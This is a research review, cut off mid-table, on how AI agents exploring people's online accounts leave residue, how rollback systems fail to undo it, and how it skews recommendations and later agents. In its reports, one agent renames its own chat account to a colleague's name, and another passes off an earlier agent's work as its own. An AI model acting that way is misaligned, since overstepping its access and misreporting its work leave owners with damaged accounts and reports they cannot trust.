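The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of requirements that the agent cannot see. When the agent submits its work, it is told only the first requirement it failed. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of these tasks with AgentRewind, up from 62.2% without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing collection of command-line tasks, it completed 83.1%, up from 78.7%. The larger gain was on the tasks that the researchers adapted themselves, which have many interdependent requirements.

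In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals. An agent that could only restart from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the program, which recovered the six files and kept the repairs. An account owner might want a checkpoint from just before a mistake for similar reasons.

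AgentRewind cannot give an account owner such a checkpoint, because it restores only files in the working folder. It does not undo the effects of network requests or calls to online services. The researchers also tested a version that restored the agent's context but not the folder, and it completed only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than an agent that never went back. The folder still contained changes from the abandoned attempt, but the agent had lost its detailed record of making them. An agent that used AgentRewind in an online account would have much the same problem after every rewind, because its changes to the account would remain.

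### Going back a page

Web agents can go back more simply, by reopening an earlier page. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that later work calls WebRollback. It records the web address at each step. After every action, a language model judges whether the agent has gone wrong. If so, the model chooses an earlier step, which can be several pages back, and the browser opens the address recorded there.

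The researchers tested WebRollback on live websites, using two sets of tasks. The language models they used are well behind current ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task set | Without WebRollback | With WebRollback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5 | 27.4 |
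| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6 | 51.9 |

The gains are modest, and some are no larger than the variation between runs. The experiments also measured only whether the agent completed its task, not what it left on the sites.

WebRollback restores a page in the browser but does not undo changes on the server. If an agent presses "Add to cart" and then goes back a page, the product stays in the cart because the shop has already stored it there. Each reopened page may also add an entry to the viewing history. Text that the agent typed into a form usually disappears from the page, but if the site saved it as a draft, the draft remains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method only redirects the browser and that reversing real changes can be much harder or impossible.

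Some systems try to recognise actions that going back cannot reverse. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSARA, a system that writes automatic tests for websites. TESSARA treats buttons such as "Save", "Submit" and "Send" as points after which it should not try to go back. It treats following links, typing, and ticking boxes before an explicit save as reversible. This works on a traditional form, where nothing reaches the server until the user submits it. On the repair shop's platform, TESSARA would probably treat both the autosaved draft and the click that turned off the overdue-invoice alerts as reversible. It could then go back a page, find the screen it expected and continue, with the draft still saved and the alerts still off.

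*WebOperator* (2025) also distinguishes actions that affect only temporary state from those that change stored data. Before returning to an earlier page, it tries the route in a second browser tab, so a failed attempt leaves the page in the main tab unaffected. But two tabs in one browser normally share a login, so anything the agent saves in either tab is saved to the same account.

*PrecogUI* (2026) describes a phone agent that presses Back, Close or Home and checks the screen to see whether it has returned to a stable point. On one set of phone tasks, the agent needed some form of recovery in 15.3% of runs, and 73.1% of those runs resumed successfully. The paper does not claim that these steps restore an app after an external side effect.

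### Testing whether a state has really returned

Because a matching screen can hide a changed state, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, use a stricter test on desktop tasks. They start with a successful run and replay its actions several times to make sure that the result is always the same. Then they stop partway through, let the agent do something wrong and ask it to return to the point where they stopped. Finally, they replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts as successful only if

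R = R_TC ∧ R_O

is true, where R_TC means that the replayed actions still complete the task and R_O means that the screen matches the earlier one. If the agent changed a hidden configuration file and did not change it back, the replay can fail even though the screen looks right.

Agents that were not told to return to an earlier state rarely did so successfully. When the researchers gave a model the target screen, a description of the hidden state and an explicit instruction to return to it, the success rate rose more than tenfold. This suggests that an account owner should ask an agent to restore a particular state rather than expect it to clean up unprompted. However, the tests used desktop environments that could be reset, where a failed attempt does no lasting harm.

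The test also misses any residue that the rest of the task does not involve. In the repair shop, an agent could start the reports trial by mistake, return to the customer page and correct the phone number. The remaining steps would work and the screen would match, so the test would count this as a full recovery even though the trial would still be due to renew for a fee.

### Copying a whole desktop

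Some systems save snapshots of the agent's entire computer, so they don't depend on the agent to undo its own actions. If Liu and colleagues' explorer has no snapshot of the screen it must return to, it loads the nearest earlier one and repeats the actions from there, comparing each screen with the recorded one. This saves time in a virtual machine that contains no one's data, but in a live account, repeating the actions could duplicate every draft and record they created.

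*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) copies a running desktop with its open windows, files, browser sessions and clipboard. Agents can then try different approaches in several copies, or branches, while the user keeps working in the original. A branch initially shares the original's memory and files, and TClone copies a piece of data only when the branch or the original changes it. The user can keep the most successful branch and discard the others, or return a branch to an earlier version.

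The researchers ran agents on two sets of tasks, one of 229 and one of 369. Agents finished tasks up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with copies of a full virtual machine, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU, an established Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs. TClone took about 10 seconds to create 16 concurrent copies, while CRIU took more than 50. TClone requires changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so an ordinary user could not install it as an app.

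TClone separates the branches from one another on the local computer, but not on a website. Suppose the repair shop's owner is logged in to the supplies shop and TClone makes five branches, each of which puts a different product in the cart. All five branches could use the same saved login, so the supplies shop would register one customer adding five products. Discarding four branches would remove their windows and files but leave all five products in the cart. *Atomix* (2026) identifies the same problem for agents that try several plans at once, because the abandoned plans have already made real requests and their side effects remain.

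When TClone creates a branch, it closes the copied connections to outside servers, so the branch has to open new ones. Huang and colleagues propose restricting the branch's internet access at that point, or requiring approval before it contacts a service. This would protect the account, but an agent with no access to the shop cannot learn how the shop works. Huang and colleagues state that TClone does not reverse emails or online payments.

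### Repeated actions after a restore

Many agent programs save only the agent's own state (its context and progress through the task). Restoring this can help if the agent has misunderstood something. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs and judged that returning the agent to the point just before its first serious error would have been enough in 35 of them. In most of the others, the error was already in the plan, instructions or stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. None of the 95 runs affected an outside system, so the results provide little evidence about online accounts.

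Another example in the same paper involves a user account more directly. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It opened the chat program's user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to someone else and waited until the run ended. Restoring the agent's state would have removed its mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

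Restoring only the agent can also create new residue. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500. The agent generates a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate transaction, and the recipient gets $1,000.

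Services normally use such reference numbers to prevent duplicates. If a connection fails and a program repeats its request, the service recognises the number and does not carry out the request twice. This works for conventional programs, which can send exactly the same request again. A language model writes the request from scratch each time, and small differences in computation can change its output even with settings meant to make the output repeatable.

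In a test with a simulated bank, all 10 restores led to a duplicate transfer, while 10 runs without a restore led to none. Zheng and colleagues placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test confirms that a restore can cause duplicates but does not show how often this happens in practice. They also found reports of repeated actions or related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including re-sent emails and repeated charges. None of the 12 ensured that each action took effect exactly once.

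The repair shop could have the same problem even with no payment involved. If the software running its agent restored the agent to a point before it saved the duplicate customer, the agent might save the form again. The platform would give the new record its own number, and the database would then contain 214 customers instead of 213. The agent's restored session history would mention only the second duplicate.

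ACRFence would prevent this by logging every irreversible action outside the agent's state, so that a restore cannot erase the log. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If only the reference number differed, ACRFence would return the bank's earlier response without contacting the bank again. If the recipient differed, it would block the request, show the agent the earlier one and require the agent to explicitly start a separate branch.

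The researchers have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes, for example when a user really does want to pay the same person $500 twice. ACRFence would also have to log actions that are easy to reverse, such as creating a customer record, to prevent the repair shop's second duplicate.

Planarian restores the environment but leaves the agent's context in place, which avoids part of the problem because the agent can still see what it did before the rollback. AgentRewind also rolls back the context, so the agent knows about a completed payment only if it mentioned the payment in its note.

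### Holding changes back until approval

A system can avoid the need for rollback by delaying changes until they are approved. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intercepts each operation an agent requests. It makes file changes in a separate copy, which the agent can read and continue to edit, and holds messages, network requests and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all the planned changes together against a set of rules and asks the user for approval where the rules require it. It then makes the approved changes and sends the approved messages, or discards everything.

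Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent may have good reason to read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and message a colleague, but the message should not contain the password. The researchers tested 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden change or message. Without protection, the agent made the change or sent the message in all 45. Methods based on existing safeguards stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably stop a smaller share of unplanned mistakes.

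In 15 trials, Cordon discarded unapproved file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git's restore command ignores untracked files. A more thorough Git clean-up removed the untracked files but missed changed file permissions, and the agent could continue in only 12 of the 15 trials.

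Tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds, or 23% longer, when the user approved every request. When the user rejected risky actions, the average was 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. Cordon cannot undo a message after releasing it. It also cannot protect against tools whose effects it does not see, so it has to block them or record them as outside its control.

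Holding changes back makes it harder for an agent to learn by trial. An agent can experiment with files because it sees the results in its separate copy. But if it asks an online service to create a customer record, the request waits in the outbox and the service does not reply, so the agent cannot find out that the form requires a postcode or that the platform notifies colleagues about new customers. The agents in the ServiceNow audit learned such requirements by trial and error. With Cordon, the error messages would arrive only after approval, too late to help with the rest of the session. The user could approve each experiment during the session, but the experiments would leave the same residue as without Cordon.

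Atomix can let reversible actions reach the service immediately and compensate for them if the agent abandons the plan. It holds irreversible actions until the plan is final. While exploring, an agent could then create a test record and see the service's response, but could not send a payment. This approach depends on correctly judging in advance which actions are reversible. A free trial might look reversible because the user can cancel it, but the provider may allow only one per customer.

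### What each system restores

| System | Local state | Data on the service | External effects | Derived state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian | Files and running programs in the sandbox | Database rows changed through its proxy | Not restored | Not restored |
| AgentRewind | The working folder and the agent's context | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
| WebRollback | The page in the browser | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
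| TClone | The whole desktop | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |
| Cordon | Discards unapproved file changes | Holds requests until approval, but cannot undo them afterwards | Holds them until approval, but cannot undo them afterwards | Not restored |
| ACRFence (not yet built) | Not restored | Would block repeated requests | Would block repeated payments and messages | Not restored |

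None of these systems restores derived state, which can change when an agent opens a page. A read has no compensating action. Cordon allows reads without approval, so an agent could open forty product pages, and any effect on derived state would remain even if Cordon discarded all the agent's changes.

Only WebRollback was tested on live websites, and it restores the least. An owner can use tools like AgentRewind without the provider's help, but these tools can't restore data the provider holds. The provider is better placed to offer rollback, because it can see every change to an account and already stores the old values or could start to. Guo and colleagues mention two databases, Neon and Dolt, that can create separate branches of their data. If the repair shop's platform used one, it could give the agent a branch of the shop's records to explore and delete the branch afterwards. The agent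 would get realistic responses without changing the real records, if the platform also blocked emails, payments and trial sign-ups from the branch.

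## Effects on recommendation and advertising profiles

A recommender system is software that chooses which products, videos or posts to show each user, usually from that user's past activity. It normally treats an agent's visits as the account holder's own. Deleting those visits from the visible history does not always remove their effect on recommendations.

### How events become a profile

Early recommender systems mostly learned from ratings that people gave deliberately. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, describe a later shift to implicit signals such as clicks, scrolling, purchases and the time a person spends on a page. In outline, a system that uses these signals works in four steps:

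1. The service logs each event, such as a search or a click, with the account and the time.
2. It gives each event a weight, which can depend on the type of event and its age.
3. It combines the weighted events into a profile, often a list of numbers that a person could not read.
4. It scores the available items against the profile and shows those with the highest scores.

The user's reactions to these items become new events, and the cycle repeats.

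Some actions can affect recommendations much more than others. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study of TikTok in which liking videos and following their creators led to the most personalised content. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) points out that watching a video also affects recommendations, even if the viewer presses nothing. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) finished one long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to offset it.

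An exploring agent could give such signals by being slow. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts that skipped videos after 0.2 to 2 seconds. If an agent needs ten seconds to study a screenshot and choose its next click, the video may play the whole time, and the app may report ten seconds of viewing.

An experiment in the same study shows that TikTok's feed closely follows the log. The researchers recorded the messages in which the app reported one account's viewing, altered them to look as if they came from four new accounts, and sent them to TikTok. The new accounts had not played any videos, but their feeds then contained about as many cooking videos as the original account's, and far more than those of accounts with no history. An agent's viewing under the owner's login would probably count in the same way, unless the service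 detected the agent and ignored its events.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example not modeled on any real platform, a user has 200 events spread evenly over the past year, and an agent adds 40 in one hour. If all events count equally, the agent accounts for 40 of the 240, or about 17%.

Many systems give recent events more weight because tastes change. Suppose an event's weight halves every 30 days, so that an event *a* days old has the weight 2^(−a/30). The total weight of the user's 200 events is then

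(200/365) ∫₀³⁶⁵ 2^(−a/30) da ≈ 24.

The agent's 40 events from one hour of exploration are new and have their full weight, while the user's year of ordinary use has a weight of 24. The agent's share of the profile is therefore 40 / (40 + 24), or about 63%.

If the user continues at the same pace, the agent's share then falls slowly, to 46% after 30 days, 30% after 60 and 17% after 90. New events replace the weight that old ones lose, so the user's total stays at about 24. If nobody uses the account, the agent's share stays at 63%, because all events lose weight at the same rate.

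Even a large share of views may change the recommendations little if the products are varied. Forty views spread across twenty departments partly cancel out, so they shift a profile less than forty views of fishing equipment. Accounts with little history are the most vulnerable. The repair shop's owner had viewed only six products before the session, so the agent supplied 40 of the 46 views, or 87%, even without giving recent events extra weight.

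### Evidence from people's own accounts

No published experiment seems to have measured how an AI agent exploring people's own accounts affects their recommendations. The closest evidence comes from a simple script. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) asked frequent YouTube users in the United States to install a browser extension for four weeks. During the second and third weeks, the extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes for one group while the browser was open.

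In this group of 430 people, news made up 7.9% of recommendations in the first week, 16.4% while the script was running, and 19.0% in the week after it stopped. In a control group, the share was 8.3% in the first week and 7.7% in the next two. The extension then uninstalled itself, so the study does not show how long the effect lasted.

The participants' behaviour may have helped to sustain it. News made up 8.7% of the videos they watched in the final week, up from 4.5% in the first. Yu and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in the share of news among recommendations led to a 0.16% rise in its share of viewing, while the effect in the other direction was only 0.02%. This complicates any clean-up. If an agent's visits bring unfamiliar products to a shop's front page and the owner clicks on some of them, those clicks will remain in the history even after the owner deletes everything the agent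 did.

To find out how many videos the script should play, the researchers first tested it on sock puppets, which are automated accounts or browsers that imitate users. The sock puppets replayed the viewing histories of 215 real people, which had a median length of 51 videos. Adding one news video multiplied the share of news recommendations by 1.27 on average, and adding 20 multiplied it by 2.90. Adding videos equal to 20% of the history, the same ratio as 40 events to 200, multiplied it by 2.38.

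These results show that software can change a person's recommendations without the person choosing any of the videos. They probably overstate the effect an exploring agent would have with the same number of visits, because the script played only news and an agent would open many unrelated things. But an agent might also search, like or subscribe while trying out the controls, and the script did none of these.

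### What deletion can remove

Whether deleting an event removes its effect depends on how the system uses the history. Two standard methods show the difference. One compares items by how often the same people choose them and scores item j for user i as

score(i, j) = Σₖ rᵢₖ sₖⱼ,

where rᵢₖ is 1 if the user has viewed item k and 0 otherwise, and sₖⱼ measures the similarity of items k and j. Deleting the view of item k changes rᵢₖ to 0, so it no longer contributes to the user's next list. A small trace remains in the similarities, which the system calculated from everyone's events.

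The other method, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and scores the pair by their product:

score(i, j) = uᵢ · vⱼ.

The system learns these numbers from past events during training. Individual events do not appear in the formula, so deleting one from the history does not change the formula's result until the service updates uᵢ without that event. The item's numbers vⱼ also keep any influence the event had until the service retrains them.

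Commercial services can combine several methods, and users seldom know which ones apply to them. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) notes that people largely cannot access their profiles. An account owner therefore has to judge whether a deletion worked by whether the recommendations change. Researchers have the same problem, so they test the controls from outside.

### Tests of YouTube's controls

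The largest of these tests is a 2022 study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, described in Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* An extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own controls in the background, chosen at random. The researchers then measured how many similar videos YouTube recommended. According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out entire topics, because this could create echo chambers.

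Liu, Wu and Resnick obtained much better results with sock puppets in August 2022 (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2023). Each sock puppet watched 40 videos on one of four topics, for up to 30 minutes per video, then used one control 40 times. The table gives the topic's share of homepage recommendations before and after this second stage for three of the seven groups.

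| Topic | Did nothing | Deleted watched videos | Pressed "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 20% → 22% | 20% → 0% | 18% → 0% |
| Antitheism | 32% → 38% | 32% → 24% | 42% → 2% |
| Political left | 20% → 34% | 30% → 0% | 28% → 10% |
| Political right | 32% → 42% | 24% → 4% | 26% → 2% |

Deletion reduced the topic's share of recommendations by 77% on average, and "Not interested" reduced it by 88%. Deletion removed nearly all the recommendations for three topics, but the change for antitheism was not statistically significant. Antitheism still made up 24% of recommendations after deletion, more than double its 11% share before the sock puppets watched anything. However, each percentage comes from only about 50 recommendations, and one different result among four topics could be due to chance.

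The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Mozilla's volunteers had long histories and could go on watching videos like those they had rejected. The sock puppets had little history except the 40 videos, and used their assigned control 40 times in succession. When an owner cleans up after an agent, the unwanted events are recent and few enough to delete one by one, as they were for the sock puppets, but the account, like the volunteers', also contains years of real activity. Neither study shows what happens when someone deletes an hour's events from such an account.

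None of the controls had a significant effect on the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video. Liu, Wu and Resnick suggest that these recommendations depend more on the video that is playing than on the user's history. The homepage is therefore a better place to check whether a deletion worked.

The owner also needs to know that the controls exist. In a survey accompanying the sock-puppet study, only about half of adult YouTube users in the US knew that they could delete a video from their watch history, and 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" option.

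### Newer evidence from TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested disinterest signals in TikTok's mobile app for videos on cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. In the cooking test, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the counts were 89 and 3.

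The researchers then copied the accounts to compare different behaviors starting from the same history. In an initial test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos. It fell to 16% for copies that skipped them and to 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the figure for an account with no interest in cooking. In a larger set of 15 runs covering all three topics, "Not interested" was significantly more effective than skipping in ten and about equally effective in the other five.

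Next, some accounts started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that had previously skipped these videos saw significantly more of them than matching accounts that kept skipping. After "Not interested", this happened in 5 of the 15 runs. The researchers call it a relapse, but the comparison does not show that TikTok had retained the old interest, because a new account that starts watching a topic also gets more of it, and this stage did not include a new account for comparison. The results do show that the suppression of a topic often does not last if the user watches it again, even out of curiosity.

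Kaplan and colleagues did not test deletion. Marking a video "Not interested" adds a negative event to the log but leaves the earlier viewing there. The account owner can reject unwanted videos only after they appear, and rejecting a video may not always prevent that same video from reappearing. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 8% of users in data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, saw videos again that they had already reported.

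An exploring agent might press these controls itself. "Don't recommend channel" is an ordinary menu item, and an agent that tries it on the owner's favourite channel could remove that channel from the homepage. The owner would have little reason to look for the cause, because nothing on the screen would show that a recommendation was missing.

All these figures may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audits reproduced poorly and that their results stayed valid only briefly, and YouTube's system may have changed a great deal since 2022.

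### Agent activity in pooled training data

A service uses each person's events to build that person's profile, and it also trains its models on everyone's events together. An agent's session of 40 events could dominate the account owner's profile but would make almost no difference to a model trained on millions of people's events. The effect on shared models depends on how much of the total activity comes from agents.

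Two studies used data from Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 whose users are all AI agents. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) scored the agents on five signals, including reputation, a verified email address and a proven link to a human owner. They put the top 40% in a high-validation group and the bottom 40% in a low-validation group. They then used the agents' upvotes to train a click model, which predicts how users will respond to the items they see.

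They measured the model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen upvoted item higher than a randomly chosen item without an upvote. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. When low-validation agents replaced high-validation ones in half of the training data, the AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. This is a drop of about 8.5%, and it removed more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

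This is evidence that the quality of agent activity affects a model, but not that agents make recommendations worse for people. Both groups consisted of agents, and the model predicted agents' votes. The data also cover only 12 days on one site, and the researchers did not assign agents to the groups at random.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) used ten weeks of Moltbook data to test whether an agent's past activity reveals preferences. It compared nine methods for predicting which new forums an agent would post or comment in next. Each method suggested ten forums per agent and was scored on the share of the agent's actual new forums that its suggestions included. Suggesting the most popular forums scored 2.3%, about the same as the best method. Matrix factorisation, which learns a separate profile for each agent, scored 1.5%.

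Sparse data alone did not explain this. Among agents with at least 100 recorded interactions, matrix factorisation found only 0.24% of the new forums, against 0.84% for the method that compares items. The agents' descriptions of their own interests did not help either. Li and colleagues warn that such activity could pollute the training data of platforms that people use and weaken their personalisation.

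Moltbook is a poor substitute for such platforms. Its agents have their own accounts, so their events never mix with a person's. The data record where agents wrote but not what they read, and the test excluded forums that an agent had already visited, so it could not detect agents returning to their favourites. An agent that someone sends to buy printer paper might reveal that person's needs quite accurately, but an explorer that opens whatever it has not yet tried, like the one in *OS-Wizard*, probably reveals much less.

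### Keeping a session out of the profile

Li and colleagues suggest that platforms detect agents and exclude their activity from training. In a shared account, a service would have to do this for each event, because removing the whole account would also remove the person's activity. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) defines recommendation for a setting where each request comes from either a user or that user's agent. The definition still uses their joint history, so labeling who made each request would not by itself keep an agent's exploration out of the profile.

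Even if a shop detects an agent, it cannot tell from a click whether the owner asked to see a product or the agent was finding out what a filter does. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that any action an agent takes on its own could also have resulted from a private instruction from its owner. The software that runs the agent is better placed to distinguish these cases, and could mark a session as exploratory if the shop accepted such a label.

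Owners can use some controls, whose names and effects vary by service. Kaplan and colleagues list three on TikTok: refreshing the feed, filtering by keyword and marking videos "Not interested". Google's My Activity page let the YouTube researchers clear an account's entire YouTube history in 2022, but an owner who did this would also lose the record of their own tastes. It is better to note when the agent's session starts and ends, and delete only the events from that period.

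Some services also offer a private session, which is meant to keep activity out of recommendations, or let users exclude particular items from their profile. A private session has the advantage of acting before events reach the profile, but the owner has to start it before the agent does anything, and the agent could switch it off while exploring. The audits of YouTube and TikTok tested neither option.

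If the agent can learn the software without the owner's orders or messages, a separate account protects the owner's profile better. Some information may still carry over between accounts on the same device. Kaplan and colleagues reset the phone's advertising identifier, a number that apps can use to recognise a device, before creating each set of test accounts, in case TikTok used it to carry information over.

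The audits measured recommended videos, so they provide little evidence about advertising. If an online shop shares its visitors' activity with advertising companies, the forty product views could affect the advertisements the repair shop's owner sees on other websites. Deleting the views from the online shop's own list might not delete those companies' copies, in which case the visits would have become an external effect.

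## How leftovers change what later agents do

An agent that starts work in an account sees records, drafts and settings, but usually doesn't see who made them or why. If an earlier agent left some of them behind while exploring, the later agent may assume the owner wanted them. It can then follow its instructions correctly and still get the wrong result.

### Five routes from a leftover to an error

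The following cases are invented. A week after the exploratory session, the repair shop's owner gives a new agent some routine jobs.

The owner asks a new agent to change Petra Lind's email address, and the search returns two customers with that name because the exploring agent saved a duplicate. If the new agent edits the duplicate, Lind's invoices keep going to the old address. The instruction would have been unambiguous before the exploratory session. Ambiguity of this kind produced the highest rates of unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*.

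Next, the owner asks an agent to order six phone batteries. The agent adds them to the cart and pays for everything in it, including the two products that the exploring agent had added to see the delivery options. An agent that compared the cart with the request would notice the extra products, but it might conclude that the owner had put them there.

A later agent can mistake a leftover draft for a message the owner meant to send. For example, an exploring agent might try out a message template and leave a draft asking a supplier to cancel an order. If another agent is later told to finish and send the owner's drafts, it could cancel an order the owner needs.

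A changed setting can hide data from later agents. If the exploring agent left the customer list filtered to business customers, an agent that emails "all customers" about a holiday closure will reach only the two business customers. If the exploring agent switched the platform to German, a later search for the label "Overdue" will find nothing, and the agent may report that nobody owes the shop money.

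Finally, the owner asks for the cheapest suitable charger. The supplies shop ranks products partly by viewing history, which now includes the exploring agent's forty views. An agent that compares only the first ten results may miss the cheapest one. Sorting by price would avoid this.

A careful agent can spot a second record or an unexpected product. Hidden customers and low-ranked chargers are harder to spot because they are not on the screen. *SWE-Residual* cites earlier evidence that language models struggle to notice what is missing from a text. No published study appears to measure how often any of these five errors occurs.

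### Accepting what is already there

The closest measurements to the draft case come from programming. *SWE-Residual* tested five models on tasks that another agent had already attempted. Each earlier agent had declared its work complete, but the work still failed some hidden tests. The new agent received the original request and the altered files, with no warning that anything was wrong. The models also did the same tasks from a clean copy. The table shows the results for tasks in code repositories.

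| Model | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Failed runs from inherited work that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

The inherited work was usually close to correct, and the median example already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The models passed 73–88% of the tests that the inherited work failed when they started clean, but only 14–48% when they started from that work. They looked at the earlier changes every time and never discarded them to start again. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the files, ran the visible tests and submitted the work without editing anything, then described the earlier agent's work as its own in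 its closing message.

The researchers use the term "acceptance bias" for an agent's tendency to decide what remains to be done based on the existing work, without checking that work against the request. GPT-6-Sol was somewhat less prone to this. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, it identified the fault but tried and failed to repair it. *SWE-Residual* also cites a benchmark, FixedBench, in which agents made the opposite mistake, often making unnecessary changes when the reported problem had already been solved.

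An agent that finds a half-written email may accept it in the same way, but the size of these drops does not apply to exploration, because the earlier agents were seriously attempting the same task. Reviewers also excluded examples with unrelated or incidental changes, and most of what an exploring agent leaves behind is of that kind.

### Tasks run without a reset

Most benchmarks remove leftovers, so they cannot show how those leftovers affect later tasks. *LegacyWorld* (2026), for example, starts every run in a fresh Windows virtual machine and discards all changes after scoring.

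*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a training system that skips most of this cleaning, because fully resetting a phone takes several minutes. After each task it only returns to the home screen, so changes to files and the clipboard can persist into the next task. The researchers consider this useful practice for messy real conditions. They still reset the phones periodically, because accumulated changes could make the tasks trivial. If a task is to create a folder that already exists, the agent can succeed by doing nothing, so leftovers can raise a score as well as lower it.

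Two studies compare continuing with resetting. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents worked through long data analyses, and the researchers reset the code environment once partway through. Resetting helped on tasks where agents without a reset did badly on the later steps, and hurt where they did well. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers grouped tasks by the same results they used as the baseline. Tasks with unlucky baselines would tend to improve on a second attempt even if the reset did nothing.

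*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares research agents that keep their work between tasks with agents that start fresh each time. Keeping earlier work helped most when time or computing power was short. But agents sometimes applied an earlier lesson too broadly and restricted their search because of assumptions that were false for the new task.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of exploration residue on later success. One that did would need four groups, because exploring changes both the account and the agent's notes. Let p(a, n) be the later success rate with account a, either clean or with leftovers, and notes n, either kept or absent. The harm from the leftovers alone is then

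p(clean, absent) − p(leftovers, absent),

and the benefit of the notes alone is

p(clean, kept) − p(clean, absent).

Comparing only explored accounts with untouched ones would combine the two effects, and they could cancel out.

Such an experiment needs many identical accounts that do not affect one another. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, describe a way to provide them cheaply. Parallel runs share one running copy of the software, but each has its own "state capsule", which contains its data. For a web shop, the capsule includes a private branch of the database, the login session, temporary stored data and the browser profile. If Wᵢ is everything that run i can change, the system requires

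Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ = ∅

for any two different runs, meaning that no two runs can change the same data.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical example of a shopping cart. When run A adds a product, run B's cart doesn't change. To reset A, the system pauses A's new requests, lets current ones finish and prepares a clean capsule. It then switches A to the new capsule in one step and rejects any late request meant for the old one, so a delayed click cannot put a product in the clean cart.

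With eight parallel runs on one set of test websites, each run needed 464 MiB of memory, compared with 2,103 MiB when each had its own copy of the software. Task success was also higher than with separate copies in all 12 comparisons of model and benchmark. This gives no sign that the runs disturbed one another, but it is not a direct test. The method also requires control of the shop's server. On a live shop, parallel runs under the account owner's login would still share one cart, as TClone's branches would.

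### How errors spread through an agent's memory

Many agents save notes or records of past tasks and consult them later. An exploring agent's notes may be wrong, and they remain in its memory even after someone cleans up the account.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents store their own past work as examples. One agent answered questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and a third classified network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 examples and then followed one of four rules for adding more. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

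| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
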